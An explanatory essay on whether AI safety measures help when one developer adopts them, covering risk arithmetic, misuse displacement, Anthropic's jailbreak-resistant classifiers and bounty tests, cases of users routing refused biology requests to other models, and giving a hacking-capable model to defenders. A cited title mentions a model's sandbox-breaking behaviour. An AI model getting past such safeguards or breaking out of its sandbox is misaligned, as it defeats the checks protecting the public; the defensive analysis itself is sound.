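# Which AI safety measures still work when only one developer adopts them

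## How one developer's precautions change the total risk

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. In May 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta had the top scores on the capability index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. All four are American and mainly sell access to closed models, which customers can query but not download. The Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek were some months behind, mostly with open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of such a model (the numbers it learned in training) and then run and alter the model.

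AI developers compete for customers, researchers and hardware, and most of the precautions they take are voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that a firm that invests heavily in reducing risk may become less competitive than firms that prioritize speed. A company that delays a release for more testing, for example, may lose customers to a less cautious rival. If the rival's model then causes the harm that the testing was meant to prevent, the delay may have done little to reduce the total risk.

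How much one developer can reduce the total risk depends on the precaution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that AI risks are "usually best addressed by coalitions rather than individual companies or countries". But it also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and a company that can prevent its own incident doesn't need a coalition. A precaution's unilateral benefit is the reduction in total risk when only one developer adopts it. Estimating this benefit correctly matters because, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, it wastes effort to press single firms for something that only works internationally, or to negotiate agreements over something that each firm could do alone.

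### Three ways in which efforts combine

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can easily keep from others once it exists, as Whiteside (2009) explains in a review of a book on the subject. The classic example is a lighthouse. Protection from an AI catastrophe fits the definition well, since it covers people who have never used an AI model.

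Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, argued that individual contributions to a public good can combine in ways other than addition. Economists had long assumed that the amount of the good was the sum of what everyone put in. In the notation of Hirshleifer (1985), a correction to that paper, X is the amount of the good the community gets and xᵢ is what member i contributes.

- Additive goods: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. When neighbours clear litter from a park, every bag counts, whoever fills it.
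- Weakest-link goods: X = min(xᵢ). If ten households share a street door, the building is as secure as the most forgetful tenant leaves it.
- Best-shot goods: X = max(xᵢ). When a whole street looks for a lost dog, one finder is enough.

*Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) applies the same division to countries, and a review by Anomaly (2009) goes through its cases. Slowing climate change is additive, so it can succeed without Monaco, which emits too little to matter. Polio eradication is a weakest-link good because one country that harbours the virus can reinfect the rest. A missile system that diverts an asteroid is a best-shot good because a single rich country could supply it for everyone.

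Hirshleifer's theory predicts that people free ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods. Under the weakest-link rule, anyone who contributes less than the others lowers the result for everyone, including themselves, so each member has a reason to match the others but not to exceed them. Under the best-shot rule, each member can hope that someone else will do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the predicted pattern. A developer that can supply a best-shot good in full on its own may therefore still be tempted to wait for a competitor to supply it.

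Blomquist and colleagues find all three kinds within AI safety. Shared standards for assessing models need broad participation, unsafe development in any one place can endanger everyone, and a breakthrough in, say, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has some property) would need only one discoverer. There is therefore no single answer to whether AI safety measures help when only one developer adopts them, and it's more useful to start from the kind of harm.

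### Accidents

Take first the harm that a developer's own system causes without anyone intending it. Let pᵢ be the probability that developer i's systems cause a catastrophe over some period. The chance that developer i gets through the period safely is 1 − pᵢ. If the developers' failures are independent of one another, the chance that all of them get through is the product of these terms, and the total risk is whatever remains:

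total risk = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

With five developers at 5% each, the chance that nothing goes wrong is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, which leaves a total risk of 22.6%. If one of the five brings its own risk to zero and the others change nothing, the total is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. The 5% is purely illustrative, but the structure holds for other numbers:

| Situation | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Five developers at 5% | 22.6% |
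| One reaches zero, four stay at 5% | 18.5% |
| All five halve their risk to 2.5% | 11.9% |
| One reckless developer at 30%, four at 5% | 43.0% |
| The same, after one of the four reaches zero | 40.0% |
| The same, after the reckless one comes down to 5% instead | 22.6% |

If one developer eliminates its own risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk falls by that amount multiplied by the chance that no other developer causes one. In the first example, the reduction is 5% × 81.5%, or 4.1 percentage points. The reduction is smaller when competitors are more reckless (3.0 points if one competitor's risk is 30%), but it reaches zero only if some competitor is certain to cause a catastrophe. Accident prevention therefore behaves much like an additive good. When the individual risks are small, the total is close to their sum, and on a logarithmic scale the contributions add up exactly. One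 careful company still lowers the total risk in a careless industry, though the most careless company could lower it more.

The assumption that different developers' systems fail independently is weak. Developers train similar designs on overlapping data with similar methods, so a flaw in a common method could show up in all their systems. Bengio and colleagues warn that even models that look independent may share vulnerabilities, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, describes similar concerns in both fields about agents that fail in the same way because they share components. Only six of the reviewed papers connected the two fields on this subject, so good estimates of how strongly failures are correlated are unlikely.

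One developer's precautions reduce the total risk by less when developers' failures are correlated. If the five developers' failures coincide perfectly, the total risk is only 5%, compared with 22.6% if they are independent. But a single developer that fixes its own model then doesn't lower the total risk, because whenever its model would have failed, the other four fail too. An intermediate case is probably more realistic. Suppose a common flaw carries a 3% risk, and each developer has enough separate risk to bring its own risk to 5%. The total is then 12.6%, and one developer that removes both sources of risk from its own systems lowers it to 10.8%. That reduction of 1.8 points is less than half of the reduction under independence. Correlation also makes it more valuable to tell others about a fix, because repairing a common method can protect every company that uses it.

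The formula also holds the other developers' risks fixed when one developer becomes more careful. But if the careful developer's customers leave for a rival, the rival's risk may grow, because some accidents become more common as more people use a poorly protected model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, give the examples of models offering harmful health advice or assisting suicide attempts.

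### Misuse

Deliberate misuse works differently because the person behind it can choose which model to use. Suppose a group wants help with an attack and five models could help equally well. If one developer trains its model to refuse, the group opens an account with another company, and the chance of an attack stays the same. This shift of a harmful use from a protected model to a less protected one is called displacement. If displacement is complete, the risk doesn't fall until all five models refuse. Safety from misuse is then a weakest-link good, meaning that it depends on the least protected model. Adversaries make this worse by actively looking for that model.

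When one developer's model refuses to help, would-be attackers seldom all switch to another. Some give up at the first obstacle, or lack the skill to use anything but a polished product. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and are concerned instead about highly motivated actors. Two models of equal overall ability also aren't always interchangeable. Williams and colleagues note that someone could combine models with slightly different strengths to do more harm than either allows alone. In that case, a refusal from one model removes part of what the attacker needs.

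The price of running open-weight models offers little protection, at least against hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, tested models in simulated attacks on computer networks. A long run cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Refusals were not much of an obstacle either. When V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, the testers asked again.

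A refusal does reduce the total risk when the refusing model is more capable than all others, because an attacker who switches gets a weaker tool. The benefit lasts as long as the developer's lead, which is the time a competitor needs to match its current capability. If a new capability in the wrong hands would cause a disaster with a probability of 2% a year, a six-month lead lowers the probability of that disaster by about one percentage point. A developer that stays six months ahead and refuses with each new model delays attackers' access to every new dangerous capability by six months, but can't prevent it permanently.

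Several groups have measured how long such leads are, usually by comparing open-weight models with closed ones:

- AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from 4 months earlier on short hacking tasks and from nearly 7 months earlier on the simulated networks. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.
- Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*, reported a gap of 6 to 7 months in hacking capability in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. For general capability its figure in May 2026 was 4 months.
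- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, arrived at 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are private and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, but all of these figures show a lead of months. They may also overstate how long attackers are delayed, because an attacker could use a closed model with poor safeguards instead of waiting for an open-weight one. Still, AISI treats the gap as time for the people who defend computer systems to prepare. If they use it well, some of the benefit outlasts the lead.

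### Absolute and marginal risk

Accidents and misuse differ in how a model's absolute risk compares with its marginal risk. Absolute risk is all the risk the model poses, whatever other models exist. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to what other available models already pose. In the accident example, each developer has an absolute risk of 5% and a marginal risk of 4.1%, so the choice of measure hardly matters. But when a determined attacker can choose among five equally helpful models, each model might have an absolute risk of 5% and a marginal risk of zero.

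Marginal risk can only be measured against a baseline, and some harms don't have one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure for estimating misuse risk. The first step is to estimate how likely an attack is without any language model, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement, and the second is to estimate what the models add. According to the paper, this applies differently when people lose control of an AI system, because the system itself is then the source of the danger. A developer therefore can't excuse losing control of its own system by arguing that the harm was available elsewhere.

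Where a baseline exists, comparing a new model against it is reasonable up to a point. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open-weight model adds little risk if it only offers capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, but warns that a comparison on release day doesn't establish how much harm can follow. In its example, DeepSeek's R1, stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical once someone gets past the safeguards, and later retraining can weaken those safeguards further.

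When five developers have equal models, each model adds no risk beyond what the other four already pose. A developer that considers only its own marginal risk can therefore correctly conclude that its safeguards alone would make no difference. If all five reason this way, the absolute danger remains unchanged.

The choice of baseline can increase total risk over time. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already on the market, and find that developers' policies are inconsistent about which they use. The second baseline rises as riskier models are released. If each new model adds 10% to the existing risk, every release looks tolerable, but the risk more than doubles after eight releases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this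 a "boiling frog" dynamic.

### What a precaution costs

So far this section has assumed that precautions put a developer at no disadvantage. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe three disadvantages in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The company spends money on testing, data and research, and sometimes gives up revenue from products it decides not to build. It usually finishes later because it must satisfy more constraints. It may also lose the advantages of arriving first, which can include winning customers who then find it troublesome to switch and securing scarce hardware and talent before others do.

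These costs can produce a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each believes it is better off defecting. Suppose that a catastrophe anywhere would cost each of the five developers above 100 units, and that removing one's own 5% risk costs 6. A developer that acts alone lowers the total risk by 4.1 percentage points, which is worth 4.1 units to itself, so it loses 1.9. If the other four have already acted, its own precaution is worth 5 units, still less than the cost. Yet if all five act, each spends 6 units to avoid an expected loss of 22.6. Even the lone precaution is worthwhile for the group, since it saves the five developers about 20 units in total, before counting anyone outside the industry, but the developer that takes it bears the whole cost.

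According to Askell and colleagues, a company that cuts its safety spending gains ground on its competitors, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. Armstrong and colleagues had already described this race to the bottom in 2016, and Anthropic has since cited the collective action problem to explain why some of its commitments depend on its competitors. The total risk also depends on which company leads, because if the careful company falls behind, a less careful one will have the most capable model in the world.

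This pressure may be weaker in practice, since Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse a pessimistic scenario. Companies that enter a market late often do better than the pioneers, and there is less reason to rush where being first is worth little. Drug companies also gain from speed, but Askell and colleagues argue that they don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of failure. Safety can also have commercial benefits. Williams and colleagues describe a "trust premium" that helps a company with a good record attract customers, partners and staff.

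Cooperation in this setting doesn't require companies to stop competing. As OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) explains, developers cooperate by taking appropriate precautions, and are more likely to do so if they expect the same of others. The paper names five conditions that help, and OpenAI's post illustrates most of them from other industries:

- High trust that others will reciprocate.
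- Shared upside, meaning large gains for everyone if all take care.
- Low exposure to loss if somebody else defects. Electronics makers had to give up lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a manufacturer that kept using it did the others little harm.
- Low advantage from defecting. A maker of USB connectors gains nothing from ignoring the standard, because its plugs won't fit.
- Shared downside if all defect. After the Three Mile Island accident the American nuclear industry set up and paid for its own inspection body.

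A precaution may thus do nothing when only one developer adopts it, because the harm moves elsewhere, or it may work but leave that developer worse off. An agreement among competitors would help with both problems, but in the second case a developer willing to accept the loss doesn't have to wait for an agreement.

### Three questions for each precaution

1. Whose failure causes the harm? If it is the developer's own system or staff, the accident formula applies, and the developer can remove its share of the risk alone. If the harm needs an outsider who picks among models, what the other companies offer matters as much as what this one refuses.
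2. Can the harm move elsewhere? That depends on whether an equally capable and less protected model exists, on how much effort it takes to switch, and, for a developer in front, on how many months its lead will last.
3. Must others adopt the measure, merely know of it, or neither? A lock works whether or not the burglar has heard of it. A sign that warns of a dog works only on people who read it. A rule to drive on the left is worse than useless until the other drivers follow it too.

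## Refusing help with biological weapons

Making a biological weapon takes knowledge and practical skill that few people have. An AI model that explains each step and troubleshoots failures could enable more people to make one. Developers therefore train their models to refuse to give this kind of help, and some add further safeguards. How much this lowers the total risk depends on what people do after a refusal.

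Anthropic introduced an extensive set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, required them for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, and Anthropic could no longer rule it out. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 for the same reason.

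Anthropic designed these protections around attackers without expert knowledge, who would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Getting those answers would require a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A jailbreak that works for only one question is of little use to these attackers, so Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work for most questions in a field. Anthropic acknowledges in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that its protection is weaker against attacks that need only a little guidance.

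### What each layer does

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Anthropic did this before ASL-3, and it's weak on its own. In May 2025 anyone could find universal jailbreaks online that worked on most companies' models.
- Misuse classifiers are separate models that read the user's requests and the main model's answers as they appear, and cut off harmful ones. Anthropic first wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses into prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable. It then generated example conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. At first they covered only biological weapons.
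- Exemptions let vetted organisations use a model without some of the blocks. Anthropic checks that the organisation is legitimate, secures its systems and has followed the rules in the past, and it continues to monitor the account.
- Offline monitoring goes through conversations afterwards with slower and more accurate classifiers. It can't stop an answer, but it can reveal how often people get past the real-time classifiers.
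- A bug bounty pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. If a skilled tester needs 50 hours to find a good one, the top reward comes to $520 an hour.
- Threat intelligence firms search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for stolen access keys, especially those of exempt organisations.

The last three layers only help if Anthropic can fix a weakness once it learns of it. It mainly does this by having a language model write many variations on a known jailbreak, then retraining the classifier on them. Anthropic tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks. Training on the older half lowered the success rate of the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. A new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to build and one or two hours to test, although deploying it could take days. The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless material, with wrongful blocks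 rising from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of difficult biology questions.

Even with all these layers in place, Anthropic expected that an effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on up to 10–20% of days. Such intermittent access would hinder someone who needs steady help over months more than someone who can save up questions and ask them all on one day.

### Tests of the classifiers

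Anthropic has tested its classifiers mainly by inviting people to attack them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a test in which 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version. None found a universal jailbreak that drew out about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. A version that used a smaller model refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the main model.

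A public challenge then asked people to get past the classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who did so on the first question, four (1.2%) managed all eight, taking at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. An automatic grader told them how good each answer was, help that a real attacker would lack. But the classifiers Anthropic later deployed were smaller and tuned to refuse fewer harmless requests, and the company warned that they might be less robust than those in the challenge.

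*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) presents the newest design with detailed published figures and compares four systems. The second reads each answer together with the request that led to it. The third runs a small classifier on every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The production version replaces the small classifier with a check on the main model's internal activity, which uses very little compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic on for closer checking.

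| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Per thousand attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Reads request and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Production version | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

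A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version. They found one such jailbreak, which took 30 hours, and none that got the model to answer all eight questions.

The fall in cost is more convincing than the gain in robustness. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks, and finding one instead of four could be luck. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak also doesn't prove that none exists. Participants found none for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Still, a developer is at little disadvantage if it alone adopts a safeguard that stops one request in 2,000, rightly or wrongly,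 at a small fraction of the former cost.

Successful jailbreaks also tend to make a model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, one jailbreak reduced its accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. Because these results differ so much, the researchers warn that attackers can probably find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

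Safeguards have burdened legitimate users more as models have become more capable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why Claude Fable 5 initially blocked almost all biology requests: the model outperforms experts on some complex tasks, and the classifiers couldn't yet separate harmless requests from dangerous ones precisely enough. Blocked requests go to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5% of sessions triggered the model's safeguards on any subject, including hacking. An update in August 2026 cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went there, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biologists. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026),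 by November biomedical organisations could apply for access to Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions.

Classifiers also offer no protection when they are switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap from May 2025 to April 2026. Around 50,000 contractors who rated Claude's answers had access to models without the biology classifiers, because a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and had staff read the 62 high-risk conversations that came from neither its own teams nor planned tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were now more likely. Bounty hunters would not have found this gap, because they attack the classifiers and not the company's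 settings.

### How much a model helps a novice

A refusal reduces risk only if the answer would have helped. Anthropic tested this in 2025 with 24 people who had a science or engineering background but no experience in biology. The participants spent up to 16 hours writing a detailed plan to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists then graded the plans.

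People with the unprotected model wrote significantly better plans than those with the jailbroken model or internet search. Those with the jailbroken model did about as well as those with internet search, even though they were given an extra day because of technical problems. The unprotected model therefore helped novices, but this particular jailbreak recovered little of that help.

However, the trial had only eight people in each group, so a moderate benefit from the jailbroken model could easily have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would give the same result. In addition, the participants only had to write a plan. Growing and handling a virus takes manual skill, so a good plan may not be enough for someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

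By 2026 Anthropic was also worried about people with much more expertise. It thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such groups are the most likely to have the staff and hardware to use another model instead.

### If another model will answer

Suppose that everyone who would misuse a certain model turns to it first, and that its safeguards hold. Let s be the share of these people who then switch to another model, and q the fraction of the original help that they get there. If risk is proportional to help, refusal removes this share of the risk that the model would have added:

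1 − s × q

If 80% of the people refused by one developer's model switch to another model that helps them half as much, refusal removes 60% of the added risk. If the other model is equally helpful, refusal removes 20% of the added risk when 80% switch and none when everyone does.

The argument that refusal is futile amounts to claiming that s and q are both close to 1. It also implies that better classifiers would be wasted effort, because an attacker will either get around the safeguards or switch models, whichever is easier. If switching takes an afternoon, it makes no difference whether a jailbreak takes 50 hours or 500.

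This argument is strong mainly because of open-weight models. Misuse classifiers run on the developer's servers, so anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without the classifiers. Refusal training is built into the weights, but retraining can weaken it.

The main reply is that q is well below 1 while a developer has a lead. With the measured lag of 4 to 10 months, open-weight models would have matched Claude Opus 4 between September 2025 and March 2026, so its refusals probably no longer do much against a determined attacker. Fable 5, released in June 2026, would lose its lead between October 2026 and April 2027. These dates are rough because the measurements cover hacking and general ability, not biology, where the lag could be longer or shorter. But they fit Anthropic's judgement in August 2026 that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities that "they could not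 find anywhere else". If that judgement is right, refusal by Anthropic alone reduced the total risk at that time.

The lead gives others time to prepare. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that once its models can replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, it will identify the most worrying routes to an attack and send policymakers recommendations for early detection and response.

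Unskilled attackers may also find it harder to switch models than the futility argument implies. A less polished model is harder to use, and they also have to judge its answers. An expert can spot and correct a weaker model's wrong instructions, but a novice probably can't, so the same drop in quality hinders the novice more. This suggests that refusal by one developer works best against the people ASL-3 was designed to stop, and worst against well-funded groups with trained biologists.

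A company can also detect people who misuse its own service, ban them, and warn other companies or the authorities. It can't do any of this when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer. However, refusing a suspicious user may drive them to a model that nobody monitors.

Legal liability gives a developer another reason to refuse. If an attacker used its model, victims might sue the company even if another model would have given the same help. By itself, liability only affects who pays for the harm. It reduces the total risk if it persuades most developers to add safeguards, but it may have little influence on a company in another country that has already published its model's weights.

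Anthropic defines the harm that ASL-3 should prevent by comparison with the tools attackers had in 2023. A dangerous release by another company doesn't change that baseline, so by Anthropic's definition the safeguards still have a purpose after competitors catch up. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections regardless of other companies' actions, although it has made some more demanding measures conditional on what its competitors do. The newer classifiers cost little to run, which makes this plan easier to carry out.

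### Where refused users go

There is little direct evidence that refused users move to other models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the clearest case. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military research institute, would have changed how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. The virus causes weeks or months of severe pain.

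Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform's developers knew that these customers disliked being blocked, so they had built a mechanism that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the network that disguised the users' location, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days, and the developers then extended the rerouting to biology prompts in general. They also wrote a test that failed if a request of the kind Claude rejects reached Claude.

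In this case displacement was close to complete, and the scientists didn't have to do anything to cause it. Once an intermediary has automated the switch, even users with no technical skill can benefit, which weakens the argument that unskilled people will give up. The case doesn't establish q, however, because Anthropic doesn't report how useful the competitor's answers were. Refusal also had a benefit that the formula leaves out. The blocked request led Anthropic to discover the whole platform, and other companies learned of it as a result.

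A second case from the same investigation supports the argument from the lead. A researcher in another unsupported region exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments to adapt a highly dangerous bird flu virus to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, and the exchanges all took place on two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical and far less than a stronger model would have given. The user settled for a worse tool, although a more capable model from another company might have been available.

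In other cases the safeguards gave users no reason to leave. Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two projects on toxins also went ahead largely unhindered, because Anthropic had built the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop specialists who study new compounds. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify an expert's intent, and that only vetted users should have access to the most advanced biological capabilities.

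These cases don't give a value for s. Anthropic selected them because they were unusual. The people involved were working scientists, whom Anthropic doesn't accuse of intending harm, and they may behave quite differently from a terrorist or a lone amateur. Nobody has counted the people who gave up after a refusal.

Displacement is also hard to observe. A company that refuses a request usually can't see where the person goes next, and the company that answers it doesn't know about the earlier refusal. Anthropic could see more than usual of the chikungunya platform because the platform's developers used Claude to write much of the rerouting code. Companies could learn more by comparing their records of banned accounts, but they would still miss anyone who had moved to an open-weight model on their own computer.

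## Giving a hacking-capable model to defenders first

A model's refusals stop protecting people once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. With hacking, a developer can use a temporary lead to provide more lasting protection. Many break-ins exploit flaws in software. Someone who finds a flaw can use it to attack or report it to the software's maintainers, who then issue a patch to fix it. A developer whose model finds flaws better than any other can let defenders use it before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

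### From a restricted model to two versions of one model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme to give defenders access to the model. It judged that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it didn't plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software.

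The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

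Over the next seven months Anthropic widened access in steps:

- On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications.
- On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with misuse classifiers that pass requests about hacking to a weaker model. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards.
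- Later that month the US government used export controls to suspend all access to both models, because of a jailbreak. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that both had returned by 1 July with a new classifier that blocked this jailbreak over 99% of the time.
- On 21 August it let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. As Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains, these customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't prompt the model themselves, so they can't ask it to write an attack.
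- On 6 October it opened a scheme with three levels of access, described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), to which any security team can apply.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November under the same arrangement. Fable 5.2 won't write exploits (code that uses a flaw to attack) or carry out penetration tests (simulated attacks on a system), according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2 for this work.

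### Why a repair outlasts the lead

A patch protects against attackers whichever model they use, so they can't get around it by switching models, as they can with a refusal. It also keeps working after other developers build equally capable models, even if those developers take no precautions of their own.

How much a patch helps depends on how many flaws remain, because an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose that a program has 20 flaws that a model like Mythos can find, and that an attacker with such a model has a 10% chance of breaking in through any one of them. If these chances are independent, the attacker succeeds with this probability:

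1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

Repairing ten of the flaws lowers the figure by 23 percentage points, to 65%, and repairing eight more lowers it by another 46 points, to 19%. These numbers are invented, and real defenders can gain more from the early repairs by fixing the worst flaws first. Still, repairing a small share of the flaws in each of many programs may do very little to protect any of them.

Repairs also cover only the flaws that the current model can find. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that each round of work on the Firefox browser had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find", yet Mythos 5.2 found bugs at roughly twice the rate of Mythos 5.1. New code also brings new flaws. The repairs continue to help against attackers with older models, but defenders have to repeat the work as more capable models appear.

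### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners found flaws faster than anyone could repair them. Anthropic's first update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported on 22 May that together they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The update gives no total for the partners' repairs.

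The record is more complete for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. A dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) publishes its counts makes it possible to compare May with November:

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

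Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month over this period. At that pace, patching the 4,458 still open in November would take nearly four years. The true backlog may be smaller, since some reports are false alarms, maintainers will decide that some flaws don't matter, and Anthropic misses some patches released without public notice. Duplicate reports also make flaws difficult to count. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number of reported flaws fell between October and November because many were duplicates.

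Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 repairs for 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. That percentage understates the repair rate, because most of the findings were possible flaws that nobody had yet checked or reported. But maintainers had not fixed most of the reported flaws either.

The delay comes mostly from a shortage of reviewers to reproduce each flaw and write a report, and of maintainers, often volunteers, to design a patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. False alarms explain little of the delay, since external security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and confirmed 94.2% of them. Companies that repair their own code have an easier time, and customers of Claude Security used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

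In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. The average for the whole backlog will probably be longer, because maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and an average over completed repairs leaves out the slow ones. The dashboard also counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, but users aren't protected until they install it.

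If repair is the bottleneck, a developer may achieve more by paying for repairs than by scanning more code. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised to shift support from finding flaws to fixing them, and in August it set up a fund with $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software.

### How long defenders had

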